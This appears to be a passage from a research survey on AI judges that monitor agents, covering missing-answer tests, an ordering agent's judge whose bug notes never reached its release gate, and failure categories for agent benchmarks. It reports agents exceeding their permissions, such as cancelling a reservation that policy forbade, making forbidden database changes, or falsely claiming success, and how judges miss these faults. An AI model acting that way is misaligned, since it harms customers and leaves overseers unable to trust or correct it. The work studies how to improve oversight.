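Video is harder still. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from questions about videos in *When No Answer Is Correct* and compared three versions of each question. The first gave no hint that the answer might be missing, the second allowed "None of the above" as an answer in the prompt, and the third listed it among the options. On a set of first-person videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the answer was missing 1.4%, 52.6% and 60.6% of the time, respectively. InternVL3, an open model that answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemini, did so 0%, 2.2% and 9.6% of the time.

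### Permission to refuse and the ability to notice

Models almost never object to the options without permission, and many still choose a wrong one when they have it. Their written reasoning shows two different reasons for this.

Sometimes a model finds that none of the choices is correct and picks one anyway. Kim and Jung asked GPT-5-mini for the sum of an infinite series. It correctly calculated about 1.58198, noted that the closest choice was 1.618, and selected it, even though the prompt had told it to abstain if no choice was correct. A judge that did the same would give a dropped towel the nearest stage name even if the form had an option for episodes that fit no stage.

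In other cases the model gets the facts wrong. Lee and colleagues gave Time-R1 a video of a man wiping a red car with an orange towel and asked for the moment when he used a blue one. Time-R1 gave a time and described the towel as blue. An escape option can't help here, because the model's own description fits the query.

A refusal score alone can't separate the two problems. In *Retrieving Any Relevant Moments* (Ding, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the queries concern events in soccer clips, such as a red card, and about half of the events are absent from the clip. Ding and colleagues added a classifier to three search models and trained it on these naturally absent events. F1 scores for refusals rose from at most 7.1 to between 61.7 and 64.0, with little change in how well the models located real events. The higher scores don't by themselves show a large gain in ability, because refusing every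 query would score about 68 given the dataset's overall balance of present and absent events.

AUROC better measures how well a model separates present events from absent ones. It is the probability that the model scores a present event higher than an absent one, and random guessing gives 50%. For the model Moment-DETR, the classifier raised AUROC only from 69.9% to 72.1%, while F1 rose from 0 to 64.0. The original model's confidence scores already separated present from absent events almost as well, but they never fell below the cutoff for refusing when the event was absent. For another model, FlashVTG, the classifier raised AUROC from 57.3% to 74.0%, so it did improve detection for that model.

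Using a larger model can have a similar effect to lowering the bar for refusing. Ding and colleagues found that the F1 score for refusals was 11.5 for the smallest Qwen3-VL model they tested and 54.3 for the largest, but AUROC rose only from 47.7% to 57.8%. Ling and colleagues produced a cruder version of this effect by telling models that most options in such questions are usually wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo then recognised every question without a correct option, but its accuracy on ordinary single-answer questions fell from 62.0% to 11.3%.

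Refusal training may partly work this way too. Jin and colleagues blacked out the frames showing an event, then the same number of frames elsewhere in the video, and compared how much each change lowered the model's probability for the correct times. Lee and colleagues' training made a model refuse more queries taken from other videos, but it didn't make the model's answers depend more on the event's own frames. Jin and colleagues' test uses only events that occur in the video, so it is indirect evidence about absent ones.

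Asking the model to check each option against the video seems to improve detection itself. In Wang and colleagues' test, this raised Qwen3-VL's rate of choosing "None of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and the average answer grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

### From one question to a long episode

All of these tests point the model at a possible mismatch. The query names a blue towel, so the model only has to check the towel's colour. A judge reading hours of an agent's log has to find the strange event among thousands of ordinary ones without that hint. Most of the log may also fit the permitted labels. For example, "none of the above" would poorly describe a whole towel-folding video in which the robot dropped the towel once.

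Showing a model more video may itself make it worse at noticing that the correct answer is missing. Wang and colleagues found that models given more frames answered more ordinary questions correctly but recognised fewer missing answers. When the prompt allowed it to say that no answer was correct, Gemma3-12B recognised 24.5% of missing answers from 8 frames and 18.4% from 16 different frames. Repeating the last of the 8 frames to make the input equally long gave 23.3%, so the extra content seems to matter more than the length. However, 16 frames is far less than a full day of robot video.

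Many of these tests also use an even mix of valid and invalid queries, so their results don't show how much work false alarms would create when anomalies are rare. Suppose a judge performed like Time-R1 after refusal training, reporting 62% of anomalies and 19% of normal episodes. If 100 of 10,000 episodes contained an anomaly, it would report 62 of them along with 1,881 normal episodes, and a reviewer would have to read about 31 reports to find each anomaly.

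## An ordering agent: safety failures filed as "brand voice"

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the judge for an agent that their company, Lumivate, has deployed to take food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. Unlike the towel-folding judge, this judge had a free-text field for anything that looked like a bug.

The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products, applies dietary restrictions and places an order once the customer explicitly confirms. The tests used the agent of a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two. For each synthetic conversation, a program chose a scenario, such as a cancellation or an order for a large group, along with a language and a length of five to nine customer messages. It favoured complicated scenarios, which produce the kinds of fault that the company's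 checks are worst at catching, so the results below are probably worse than they would be for ordinary orders.

### The form and the gate

For each conversation, the judge gave a pass or a fail on three axes (intent, brand voice and personalization), with a reason for each score. Zhang and colleagues don't print the definitions, but the names suggest that the judge checked whether the agent understood the customer, sounded like the brand and used what it knew about the person. The axes were a closed label set, but the judge could also write a note about a suspected bug, which served as an escape option. The form allowed the judge to pass a conversation on all three axes and describe the fault only in the note.

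Whenever the judge marked an axis as failed, software added the case to a ledger, and cases that recurred became permanent tests. A separate gate decided whether the conversation as a whole had passed. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke one of a few fixed rules that software checked after each turn, and it ignored the axes and the note. An agent that overlooked an allergy would pass as long as it kept replying and broke none of those rules.

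### What people found in the same conversations

An analyst read whole conversations, along with the agent's tool calls, to learn what the gate missed. The analyst recorded a "pattern" only when a misbehaviour recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages, which left out one-off faults.

The analyst found nine patterns in a first batch, and Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two of them, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects and the gate caught none, a recall of 0% with an upper bound of about 14%.

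The two catches in nine probably came from the ledger of failed axes, not from the gate. Judging by their numbering, the conversations in the first batch are the first 31 of the 100 in the second, and the gate failed none of the 100. If the catches did come from the ledger, 22% is a rough measure of what the judge's scores captured, and the gate's figure is 0%. The "one in five" in the paper's title pools such catches across batches, so it isn't the gate's recall either.

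A third batch had a stricter review, in which one reviewer per scenario proposed faults and a second tried to refute them. Of the 147 proposed faults, 85 were confirmed. The paper describes the second reviewer as "prompted to refute" and the process as "human-in-the-loop", so AI models may have done part of this work.

The 23 defects in the second batch rest on a single analyst's reading. To check human review in general, two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. They agreed on whether there was a defect in 72 of them (90%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.83. Kappa is well below the raw agreement because most conversations had no defect, and two people who seldom report one will often agree by chance. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations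 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Careful readers evidently miss defects too, so the true number may be higher than the review found.

### Half of the patterns had no axis

The three batches produced 30 patterns in all. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by kind and compared them with the judge's form:

| Kind of problem | Patterns | Matching axis |
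|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer is referring to | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Intent, in part |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as the need for confirmation or a budget | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as resuming normal service after an escalation | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

Fifteen of the 30 patterns had no matching axis. That count depends on how broadly one reads "intent", since an agent that places no order after a customer says "confirm" has surely ignored the customer's intention. The judge filed 28 of its 74 ledger entries under intent, 43 under brand voice and 3 under personalization. But the brand-voice entries included failures to handle a customer's confirmation, which have little to do with how the agent sounds.

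In the most worrying example, a customer asks what is in the cart, then writes, "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway." A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. It might also need to ask what the customer means, because "anyway" could mean that the drink is for someone else or that the customer hasn't realised it contains milk. The paper gives the customer's words and the type of fault, but not the agent's reply. The judge filed the case under brand voice, among complaints about style. The ledger has no safety category, so a developer looking for safety incidents couldn't search for them by category.

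### 125 notes and no failures

A failed score for brand voice doesn't reveal whether the judge had noticed the real problem. The free-text notes are better evidence. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, and Zhang and colleagues used keywords to sort the notes by subject:

| Subject of the note | Notes | Scored under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
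| Order confirmation and other guardrails | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents or state of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Of the notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart. The judge scored 113 of those conversations under brand voice, and the gate passed all 220.

The gate was working. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it reported 121 failures, all because the agent had returned no response. The judge also wrote notes on 144 conversations in that set where the agent did respond, and the gate passed all of them.

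Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detected most of the faults and that the system then lost them. There is little doubt that the judge wrote about problems and that nothing happened as a result. It is less clear whether the judge was right about those problems, because nobody matched its notes to the human findings. The judge wrote a note on 57% of conversations, while the two annotators between them found a defect in only 16 of their 80, or 20%. If that rate also held for all 220 conversations, around two thirds of the notes would be on conversations in which people found no defect.

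An experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a judge that complains often can appear perceptive. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct records of a customer-support agent, then compared the judge's verdict on each faulty record with its verdict on the correct original. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply couldn't have detected these faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, and flagged the correct originals just as often. A judge that writes bug notes on more than half of all conversations would likewise flag many that contain real faults by chance.

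Some evidence favours the judge, however. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an incident with the same agent. The agent had sometimes placed orders without confirmation, and the fixes over-corrected. In about half of the conversations from the affected period, it placed no order even after an explicit "confirm". The judge's overall signal barely moved, and only people reading the conversations caught the fault. Notes about confirmation and other guardrails appear on 105 of the 220 conversations (48%), about the share this fault would produce. If the 220 conversations date from that period, most of the notes could be correct, but neither paper says that they do.

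Sorting the notes by keyword is another weak point. A complaint that the agent asked for confirmation in a cold tone might count as a note about order confirmation, although it belongs under brand voice. The sorting matters less for the claim that the judge overused brand voice, because the judge filed 121 of all 125 notes there, whatever their subject. Those 121 include the two notes about knowledge and tools, a subject the intent axis partly covers.

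So the judge may have used brand voice as a general mark for "something went wrong", and not only as a substitute for a missing axis. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a related tendency, criteria entanglement, in which models give similar scores on separate criteria even when the work is weaker on some of them. A judge with this tendency could mark down an agent's tone because the order failed. Adding axes might then help less than expected, since one fault could lower several scores at once.

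### Why the misfiling and the zero have different causes

If the developers had added axes for safety and guardrails but left the gate alone, the allergy case could have gone into the ledger under its proper name. The gate would still have passed all 220 conversations.

Suppose the three axes had stayed the same, but the gate had failed any conversation that failed one of them. If a score "under brand voice" means a fail on that axis, the gate would have stopped at least 121 conversations, including 113 with notes about confirmation or the cart. The recorded reason would have been wrong for most of them. So the missing axes explain the misfiling, but the zero occurred because the gate didn't use the axis scores.

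Zhang and colleagues call new axes "the prerequisite" for the judge's observations to reach the gate, but their numbers don't support this. The correct label would still matter a lot in practice. A gate connected to brand voice would have stopped more than half of the conversations, and its reports wouldn't distinguish an order that was never placed from an unfriendly greeting. Developers can reasonably choose not to block a release over tone, but they are much less likely to accept an agent that ignores allergies.

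The judge used its escape option on 125 conversations. It did so far more readily than most models abstained in the missing-answer tests, but no part of the system acted on the notes.

Other judges miss the fault altogether. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 episodes run on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The form didn't cause this error, because it allowed "pass" or "fail", and "fail" would have been correct.

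Two annotators labelled 120 of these episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 or 11 of them in every version of the test, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, passed 6 without the policy. With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. A simple program caught all 11 and failed 2 of the 55 by checking only whether the database had changed when the task called for no change, or had stayed the same when the task called for one. The program had an advantage over the judges because it had the benchmark's answer on whether each task called for a change.

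Zhang and colleagues think their own judge also had trouble detecting some faults. In one example, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then says "just confirm my order". The judge must connect that last message with a proposal several messages earlier to notice that the agent has lost track of the order. They rate the judge's chance of catching such a fault as almost none, compared with "medium" for a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

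They give no counts for these ratings, which fit poorly with the notes. They class confirmation faults as faults that span several turns and rate the judge's chance of catching them as "very low", yet 105 of the 125 notes are about confirmation and other guardrails. Either the judge catches these faults much more often than the ratings suggest, or many of the notes are wrong.

### Estimating the true rate from the reported one

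If a judge or gate misses many faults, the share of conversations it reports as faulty will be too low. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out a correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let π be the true share of faulty conversations and p the share that the gate reports. Let r be its recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, and s its specificity, the share of sound conversations that it correctly passes. Its reports consist of the faults it catches plus its false alarms:

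$$p = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

Suppose a gate reports faults in 10% of conversations, with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 1 (no false alarms). The estimated fault rate is then 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. Out of 1,000 conversations, 500 would be faulty and the gate would report 100 of them.

The correction can also lower a reported rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Given the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969, the corrected rate was 2.4%, because false positives outnumbered missed cases. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

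The estimate for the hypothetical gate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.95 instead of 1, the estimate falls from 50% to 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. If specificity is 0.90, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the reports. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure specificity, so they present their estimate of a three- to sixfold undercount only as an illustration.

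*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that low recall also magnifies other errors. The denominator in the example is 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by five points. The denominator can also change with the system under test. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, Fiedler reported a denominator of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A developer who measures a judge's recall on one version of an agent can't safely assume that it holds for the next.

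*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual way to get an AI judge's recall and specificity, which is to have people label a sample that the judge has also labelled. Zhang and colleagues estimate that they would need about 200 labelled examples. Their existing figure of roughly 0.20 is unsuitable because it is the share of patterns caught. A pattern that affects 50 conversations counts as caught even if the system notices it in only one, so recall per conversation could be far lower.

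### When the gate reports nothing

In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the gate reported none, so the reported rate, p, is zero. With a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0 / 0.20 = 0, which is wrong. With a specificity of 0.95, it gives −0.05 / 0.15, or −33%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate like this means the assumed recall and specificity could not have produced the reported rate.

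The most likely error is in the assumed recall. If the gate had a 20% chance of catching each of the 23 defects independently, it would miss all of them with probability 0.8²³, or about 0.6%. But the gate checks only for crashes, missing responses and violations of a few fixed rules, so its recall for any other fault is zero by design. It also never flags such faults in sound conversations, so its specificity for them is 1. The formula then becomes 0/0, and any true rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the gate's output.

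Edwards and colleagues describe this problem in general terms: the estimator fails whenever a test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease. Rogan and Gladen held that such a process doesn't deserve to be called a test.

A gate's silence is uninformative about the true fault rate only when the gate can't respond to the fault in question. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that a silent gate never gives information about the true rate, which is correct for their gate but not for every gate. If a gate is known to catch one faulty conversation in five and flags none in 1,000, faults are very probably rare.

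A dashboard would show a 0% failure rate in both situations. In their companion paper, Zhang and colleagues use a better convention for a set of automatic tests on the same agent. They report any part without tests as "uncovered", never as 100% passed. By that convention, the gate's result for quality would have been "not measured".

### The proposed fix

Zhang and colleagues propose four more axes (state-tracking, guardrails, recovery and safety) and a gate that fails a conversation if it fails on any of these axes or the judge writes a bug note. They also want to give the judge a record of what changed during the conversation, including the cart before and after, the proposal awaiting confirmation and the customer's declared allergies. They predict that adding the axes alone would correct the labels but detect few of the faults that span several messages.

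They haven't tested any of this. They suggest adding the four axes, rerunning the judge on conversations people have already labelled, and counting how many of the missed faults it now reports. The experiment would also need a count of the sound conversations that the new gate fails. A gate that responded to every bug note would have stopped 125 of the 220 conversations, and nobody yet knows how many of those notes were right.

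## Failure categories for software agents and the rarely used "other" label

A benchmark score shows how many tasks an agent completed, but not why it failed the rest. To find out why, benchmark designers give an AI judge the record of each failed run and a list of possible causes, which sometimes includes "other". An "other" label can be counted alongside the specific causes, unlike the ordering agent's bug notes, which had no effect on its gate. But the label only helps if judges use it, and in the one scheme that reports a figure, the judge almost never did.

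That figure comes from *COCOABENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 153 tasks that combine web search, coding and reading images, such as working out an average petrol price from a year of receipts. Six models made 918 attempts and failed 712 of them. (A chart caption gives 722, and the charts for individual models add up to 718.) The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from nine causes and used "OTHER" in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified, which would be at most three of the 712.

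### How people make a list of causes

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, used a method called open coding, which starts without any categories. Three annotators read failed runs step by step and wrote a short description of each failure. They merged similar descriptions into broader categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. The runs came from customer service in a simulated shop, diagnosis of cloud-computing incidents, and open-ended work with websites and files. The result was nine causes:

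1. The agent didn't follow its instructions or plan
2. It invented, changed or left out information
3. It made an invalid tool call
4. It misread a tool's output
5. It misunderstood the user's goal
6. The user's request lacked necessary information
7. No available tool could do what the user asked
8. A safety policy or a website's access rules blocked the agent
9. A connection or service failed

Each run gets one label, for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover.

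Three people independently labelled the same 30 runs, and Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. These values are very high, but kappa only measures whether people choose the same label, so three people who all give an odd event the same ill-fitting label agree perfectly. The 30 runs also came from the three sources that had shaped the list.

Barke and colleagues labelled 45 runs from other datasets after finalising the list, which makes these runs a better test of its completeness. The published percentages for these runs correspond to only 44 labels, whereas those for the other three sources account for every run. The missing run may have fitted none of the nine causes, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the annotators judged that the list covered nearly all of these failures.

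A list of failure categories can have gaps that a high agreement score doesn't reveal, as the older MAST list shows. MAST describes 14 ways teams of AI agents fail, and *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites a kappa of 0.88 for it. When Barke and colleagues ran their own judge on 1,022 MAST runs, it assigned 7.6% of them a cause that MAST has no label for, such as a failed connection. That percentage is rough because the judge often chooses the wrong cause.

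### Four sets of instructions

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, made a shorter list by combining categories from existing benchmarks with patterns in their own runs. The prompts for the four schemes differ most in what a judge can do when no cause fits:

| Scheme | Permitted labels | Labels per run | If nothing fits | Room to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench | 9 causes | One or more | "OTHER" and a short phrase | Only in that phrase |
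| AgentRx | 9 causes | One | "Inconclusive" and a custom label | Reason field |
| AgentAtlas | 6 faults and "valid" | One | No option | Reason field |
| UniACE | 6 causes | One or more | No option | Reason field |

CocoaBench's prompt tells the judge to apply a cause whenever the failure "partially or primarily matches" it, and to "err on the side of inclusion". The judge must reply with only codes, which a short program can read. The prompt's instructions for "OTHER" conflict. One sentence says to add it if no listed cause captures the core failure, which would allow it alongside a partial match, but the next says to use it only when "truly nothing fits", which rules out using it with a partial match.

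AgentRx's tenth option is "Inconclusive (use sparingly)", under which the judge is supposed to create its own category. But the prompt's output format has no field for the new category's name. The judge can describe it in the reason field, but software that counts category numbers would record only a 10. The paper also uses the option for runs where the judge can't identify a critical failure. A count of tens would therefore mix unexplained runs with runs whose cause is clear but missing from the list. Barke and colleagues don't report how often their judge chose the option. It would rarely, if ever, be the correct answer on their benchmark, since nearly all the human labels are among the other nine categories.

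Mazaheri and Mazaheri write that they adopt AgentRx's nine causes with minor changes of wording. But their list omits the tenth option and several of the nine, including failed connections and blocked websites, and adds new entries, including looping and contaminated memory. They may have worked from an earlier version of AgentRx, since they describe a dataset of 115 runs and the dataset now has 170. The prompt they describe for their experiment uses a third list, which has six faults and a label for a valid run. A judge that sees a seventh kind of fault must call it one of the six or call the run valid.

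UniACE's prompt states that the run is "definitely a failure" and that the judge "MUST select at least one" of six causes. Three describe how a run ended (a timeout, too many steps or too much text), and two cover badly formed output and tool calls. The sixth, "reasoning deficit", covers logical mistakes, wrong approaches, useless loops and false claims to have solved the problem. It was the most common label for three of the four models in the main comparison, making up 49.2% to 71.6% of their labels. Because this label covers several kinds of failure, the counts don't show how many agents falsely claimed to have solved the problem.

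UniACE's case studies include failures that its list describes badly. In one, an agent had to name the headmaster of a British school, but the school's website blocked automated visitors, and the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps. CocoaBench has a label for anti-bot barriers, and AgentRx has one for blocked access. On UniACE's list, the obvious choice is "iteration limit exceeded", which is true but leaves out why the agent ran out of steps. In another case, an agent repeated an outdated search result about China's richest person, and the closest label is "reasoning deficit". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a step-limit label doesn't show whether the agent planned poorly or lacked access to evidence.

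### Why the judge almost never chose "OTHER"

CocoaBench's list may simply be nearly complete. Its designers wrote it after studying many runs on the same 153 tasks, so it should suit those tasks well. The failures are also alike in that the agent's final answer never matched the expected one.

But the instructions could produce the same figure even if the list of categories were much worse. Suppose an agent asked to find the cheapest flight buys a ticket without permission and then reports the wrong price. "Incorrect reasoning", which covers any failure to find a valid path to the goal, fits at least partly. The judge should therefore give that code, and it can't add "OTHER" for the unauthorized purchase because a listed code already fits.

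In one *COCOABENCH* example, an agent comparing drug trials across 47 papers kept losing its early findings because old text dropped out of its memory as the record grew. According to the explanation, the agent's logic didn't fail, yet the label is "tool result hallucination". The label's full definition mentions lost memory, but someone looking at the chart of causes would assume that the agent had made something up.

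The 0.5% figure can't settle the matter without knowing how often the judge uses "OTHER" when it should. Let π be the share of failed runs that no listed cause describes, and r the share of those runs for which the judge chooses "OTHER". If it never uses the label needlessly, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.005}{r}$$

In the earlier missing-answer tests, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided choosing a wrong option on about 80% of mathematics questions with no correct choice. If r is 0.8, π is about 0.6%, and the list is nearly complete. InternVL3 chose a listed "None of the above" for about 10% of video questions with no correct choice. If r is 0.1, π is 5%, or about 36 of the 712 runs. Neither test closely resembles classifying an agent's log, so both values are only illustrations.

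CocoaBench's judge also works under conditions that make odd events harder to notice. The prompt doesn't ask for reasoning before the codes, whereas asking a model to check each option greatly increased its use of "None of the above" in one of the video tests. The software removes every screenshot from the record, so the judge can't see anything strange that appeared only on the screen, and it cuts each remaining observation to 600 characters or fewer. Even so, 29% of the labels concern visual errors, which the judge has to infer from the agent's text and the expected answer.

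### What a human audit would settle

An audit could separate these explanations. Human reviewers would describe the main cause of each failure in a random sample of failed runs before seeing the list, then decide whether any of the nine causes captures it. If almost every run fits, the list is nearly complete. If many don't, and the judge gave them partial matches, the list has gaps despite the low use of "OTHER".

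The next step would be to rerun the judge on the same sample, with instructions to use "OTHER" whenever no cause captures the main failure, even if one partly matches. If it then labels the runs that people couldn't classify as "OTHER", the original wording caused the problem. If it still gives them ordinary codes, the judge either fails to detect the mismatch or detects it but doesn't change the label.

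*COCOABENCH* reports no human audit of its labels. Barke and colleagues' annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per run, so one person could audit a small sample of 100 runs in about 37 hours. If all 100 fit the listed categories, the true share of runs that don't fit would probably be below 3%. Showing that this share is below 0.5% would take about 600 runs that all fit, which is most of the failures in the benchmark.

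Two of the paper's examples suggest that an audit would find mistakes. In both, OpenAI's Codex attempted a task with the same name, which asks for the month with the highest profit margin on a dashboard and for a second fact. Codex answered May, with a margin of 26.0%, both times. In one example, that answer counts as correct and the failure is labeled a "format error", because Codex left out the second fact. In the other, the correct answer is March, with 15.3%, and the failure is attributed to Codex reading the underlying data instead of looking at the chart. At least one of these diagnoses must be wrong about the answer.

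AgentRx does have human labels to compare with its judge's labels. GPT-5, given only the run and the list of causes, chose the same cause as the annotators in 31% to 59% of runs, depending on the source. With added evidence about which rules the agent had broken, the best results were 46% to 66%. These scores are for one label per run. CocoaBench's judge may do better with several labels, but nobody has measured whether it does.

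The errors also show that a judge can fail to use a label that fits. In the simulated shop, the annotators blamed 13 of 39 failures on missing information in the user's request, more than on any other cause. A version of the judge with a checklist for each cause got none of these right in three attempts. Barke and colleagues found that this version used the label for not following instructions as a "catch-all", much as the ordering agent's judge used the brand voice label. A judge that overuses one label may rarely choose "Inconclusive", even when the list of causes is incomplete.

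### What closed lists do well

Designers have good reason to keep the list closed, because fixed causes make it possible to compare models. *COCOABENCH*, for example, finds that Kimi K2.5 makes more format errors and gets stuck in loops more often than GPT-5.4. If the judge could name causes freely, it might label one run "stuck on a page" and another "repeated clicking", and someone would have to decide whether these were the same problem.

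Mazaheri and Mazaheri had eight models diagnose 400 synthetic agent runs, first with the permitted labels in the prompt and then in the models' own words. Agreement with the intended labels was 69% to 95% with the list and 54% to 62% without it. Some of the drop may come from converting the free text back into labels. Software matched known phrases to labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best-fitting label for any description the software couldn't match. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this process gave 3% to 5% of answers the wrong label, but they left a human check for future work.

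The conversion also meant that the experiment couldn't reveal a fault missing from the list. The free-text prompt let the judge describe a fault without choosing a label, but the software then assigned every description, however strange, to one of the listed labels.

Cost and time also matter. AgentRx's basic judge costs about $0.05 per run, and the cheaper of the two versions that add evidence about broken rules costs about $0.18. UniACE covers more than 400,000 runs, and reading a tenth of them at 20 minutes each would take over 13,000 hours. It also makes sense to tell a judge to use "other" sparingly, because a judge that chose it for every difficult run would produce useless counts. But rare use of "other" doesn't show whether the list is complete or the judge is forcing anomalies into its categories.

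### Runs that succeed by unsafe means

CocoaBench, AgentRx and UniACE look for causes only in runs that failed. CocoaBench uses the agent's final output to decide whether a run failed, and in one shopping task it checks only the final price. An agent that found the right price but also bought the item without permission would pass, and the run would never reach the judge. By CocoaBench's main count, limiting the analysis to failed runs left out 206 of the 918 attempts.

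A judge that sees only failed runs misses a larger share of unauthorised actions as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs and does something unauthorised in 2% of its successes and 2% of its failures. Of the 20 runs with an unauthorised action, 18 are successes, so the judge can report at most two.

Failure counts can leave out unsafe actions even when a run fails. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked every failure they found in a run, including breaches of policy, but the totals include only the first failure the agent didn't recover from. In one run by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files, the annotators listed 12 steps in which the lead agent tried to contact someone by email. They called this "not good strategy" and labelled it a misunderstanding of the user's goal. They didn't note whether the user had authorised any contact.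 The run's single label came from an earlier failure to find information on a website, so the email attempts don't appear in the totals.

AgentAtlas partly addresses this with a separate field for the consequence of a mistake. Its options include an unsafe side effect and a privacy leak, so a judge can report both that an agent misread an instruction and that it exposed private data. In the synthetic runs, the eight models chose the intended consequence 77% to 88% of the time. The scheme also has a label for valid runs, so a judge doesn't have to assign a failure to every run.

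Researchers don't always use such a field. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents operating phones. One judge answered separate questions about success, side effects, efficiency and loops, but the researchers used only its answer about success. This suited their comparison because the human labels recorded only success or failure. A developer who copied the set-up to check an agent before release would discard the judge's warnings about side effects.

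Zhu and colleagues measured safety separately, using a benchmark whose judge labels each interaction safe or unsafe. When they replaced the benchmark's original software with UniACE's, the share of safe interactions fell by about 10 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B, to 21.0%, and by about 14 points for Qwen2.5-72B, to 22.9%. After reading some of the runs, they suggest that more of the agents' tool calls now worked, including unsafe ones that formatting errors had stopped before. If so, a developer who looked only at UniACE's failure categories would see fewer parsing failures and conclude that the agents had improved.

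## Toxicity ratings: one label where several fit

Sometimes more than one label fits an item. If a website asks raters to mark comments as "toxic" or "not toxic", "Nice work, genius" could reasonably get either label, because it may be an insult or a joke between friends. This makes the comment ambiguous rather than anomalous.

Developers usually compare a judge's labels with people's before they trust it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how ambiguous items distort that comparison. It proposes letting raters select several labels, but this may not work for anomalies.

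### Forced choice and response sets

Under forced choice, a rater must select exactly one label, while a response set contains every label the rater considers reasonable. In the study's toxicity task, the labels are "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", defined by how rude a comment is and how likely it is to make someone leave the discussion. The judge must select "the ONE option that best applies" under the forced-choice prompt and "ALL options that could reasonably apply" under the response-set prompt.

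A rater who would accept two labels has to break the tie under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues describe this with a short equation:

$$O = F\theta$$

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set. F describes how raters break ties, giving the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each label. O lists the resulting shares of forced-choice labels, which are often all that a dataset contains.

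Suppose that 30% of people accept only "toxic" for a certain comment, 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. Those who accept both say "toxic" 20% of the time. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.38 \\ 0.62 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.30 \\ 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

and 38% of people label the comment "toxic".

Over many runs, a judge might accept the same labels in the same proportions as people do, but choose "toxic" 80% of the time when it accepts both. Its share of "toxic" labels would then be 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.62. If the website removes a comment when at least half of its labels are "toxic", it would keep this comment if it used the human labels and remove it if it used the judge's. Response sets would show no difference, because 70% of people and 70% of the judge's runs accept "toxic".

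### Why more labels don't reveal the views behind them

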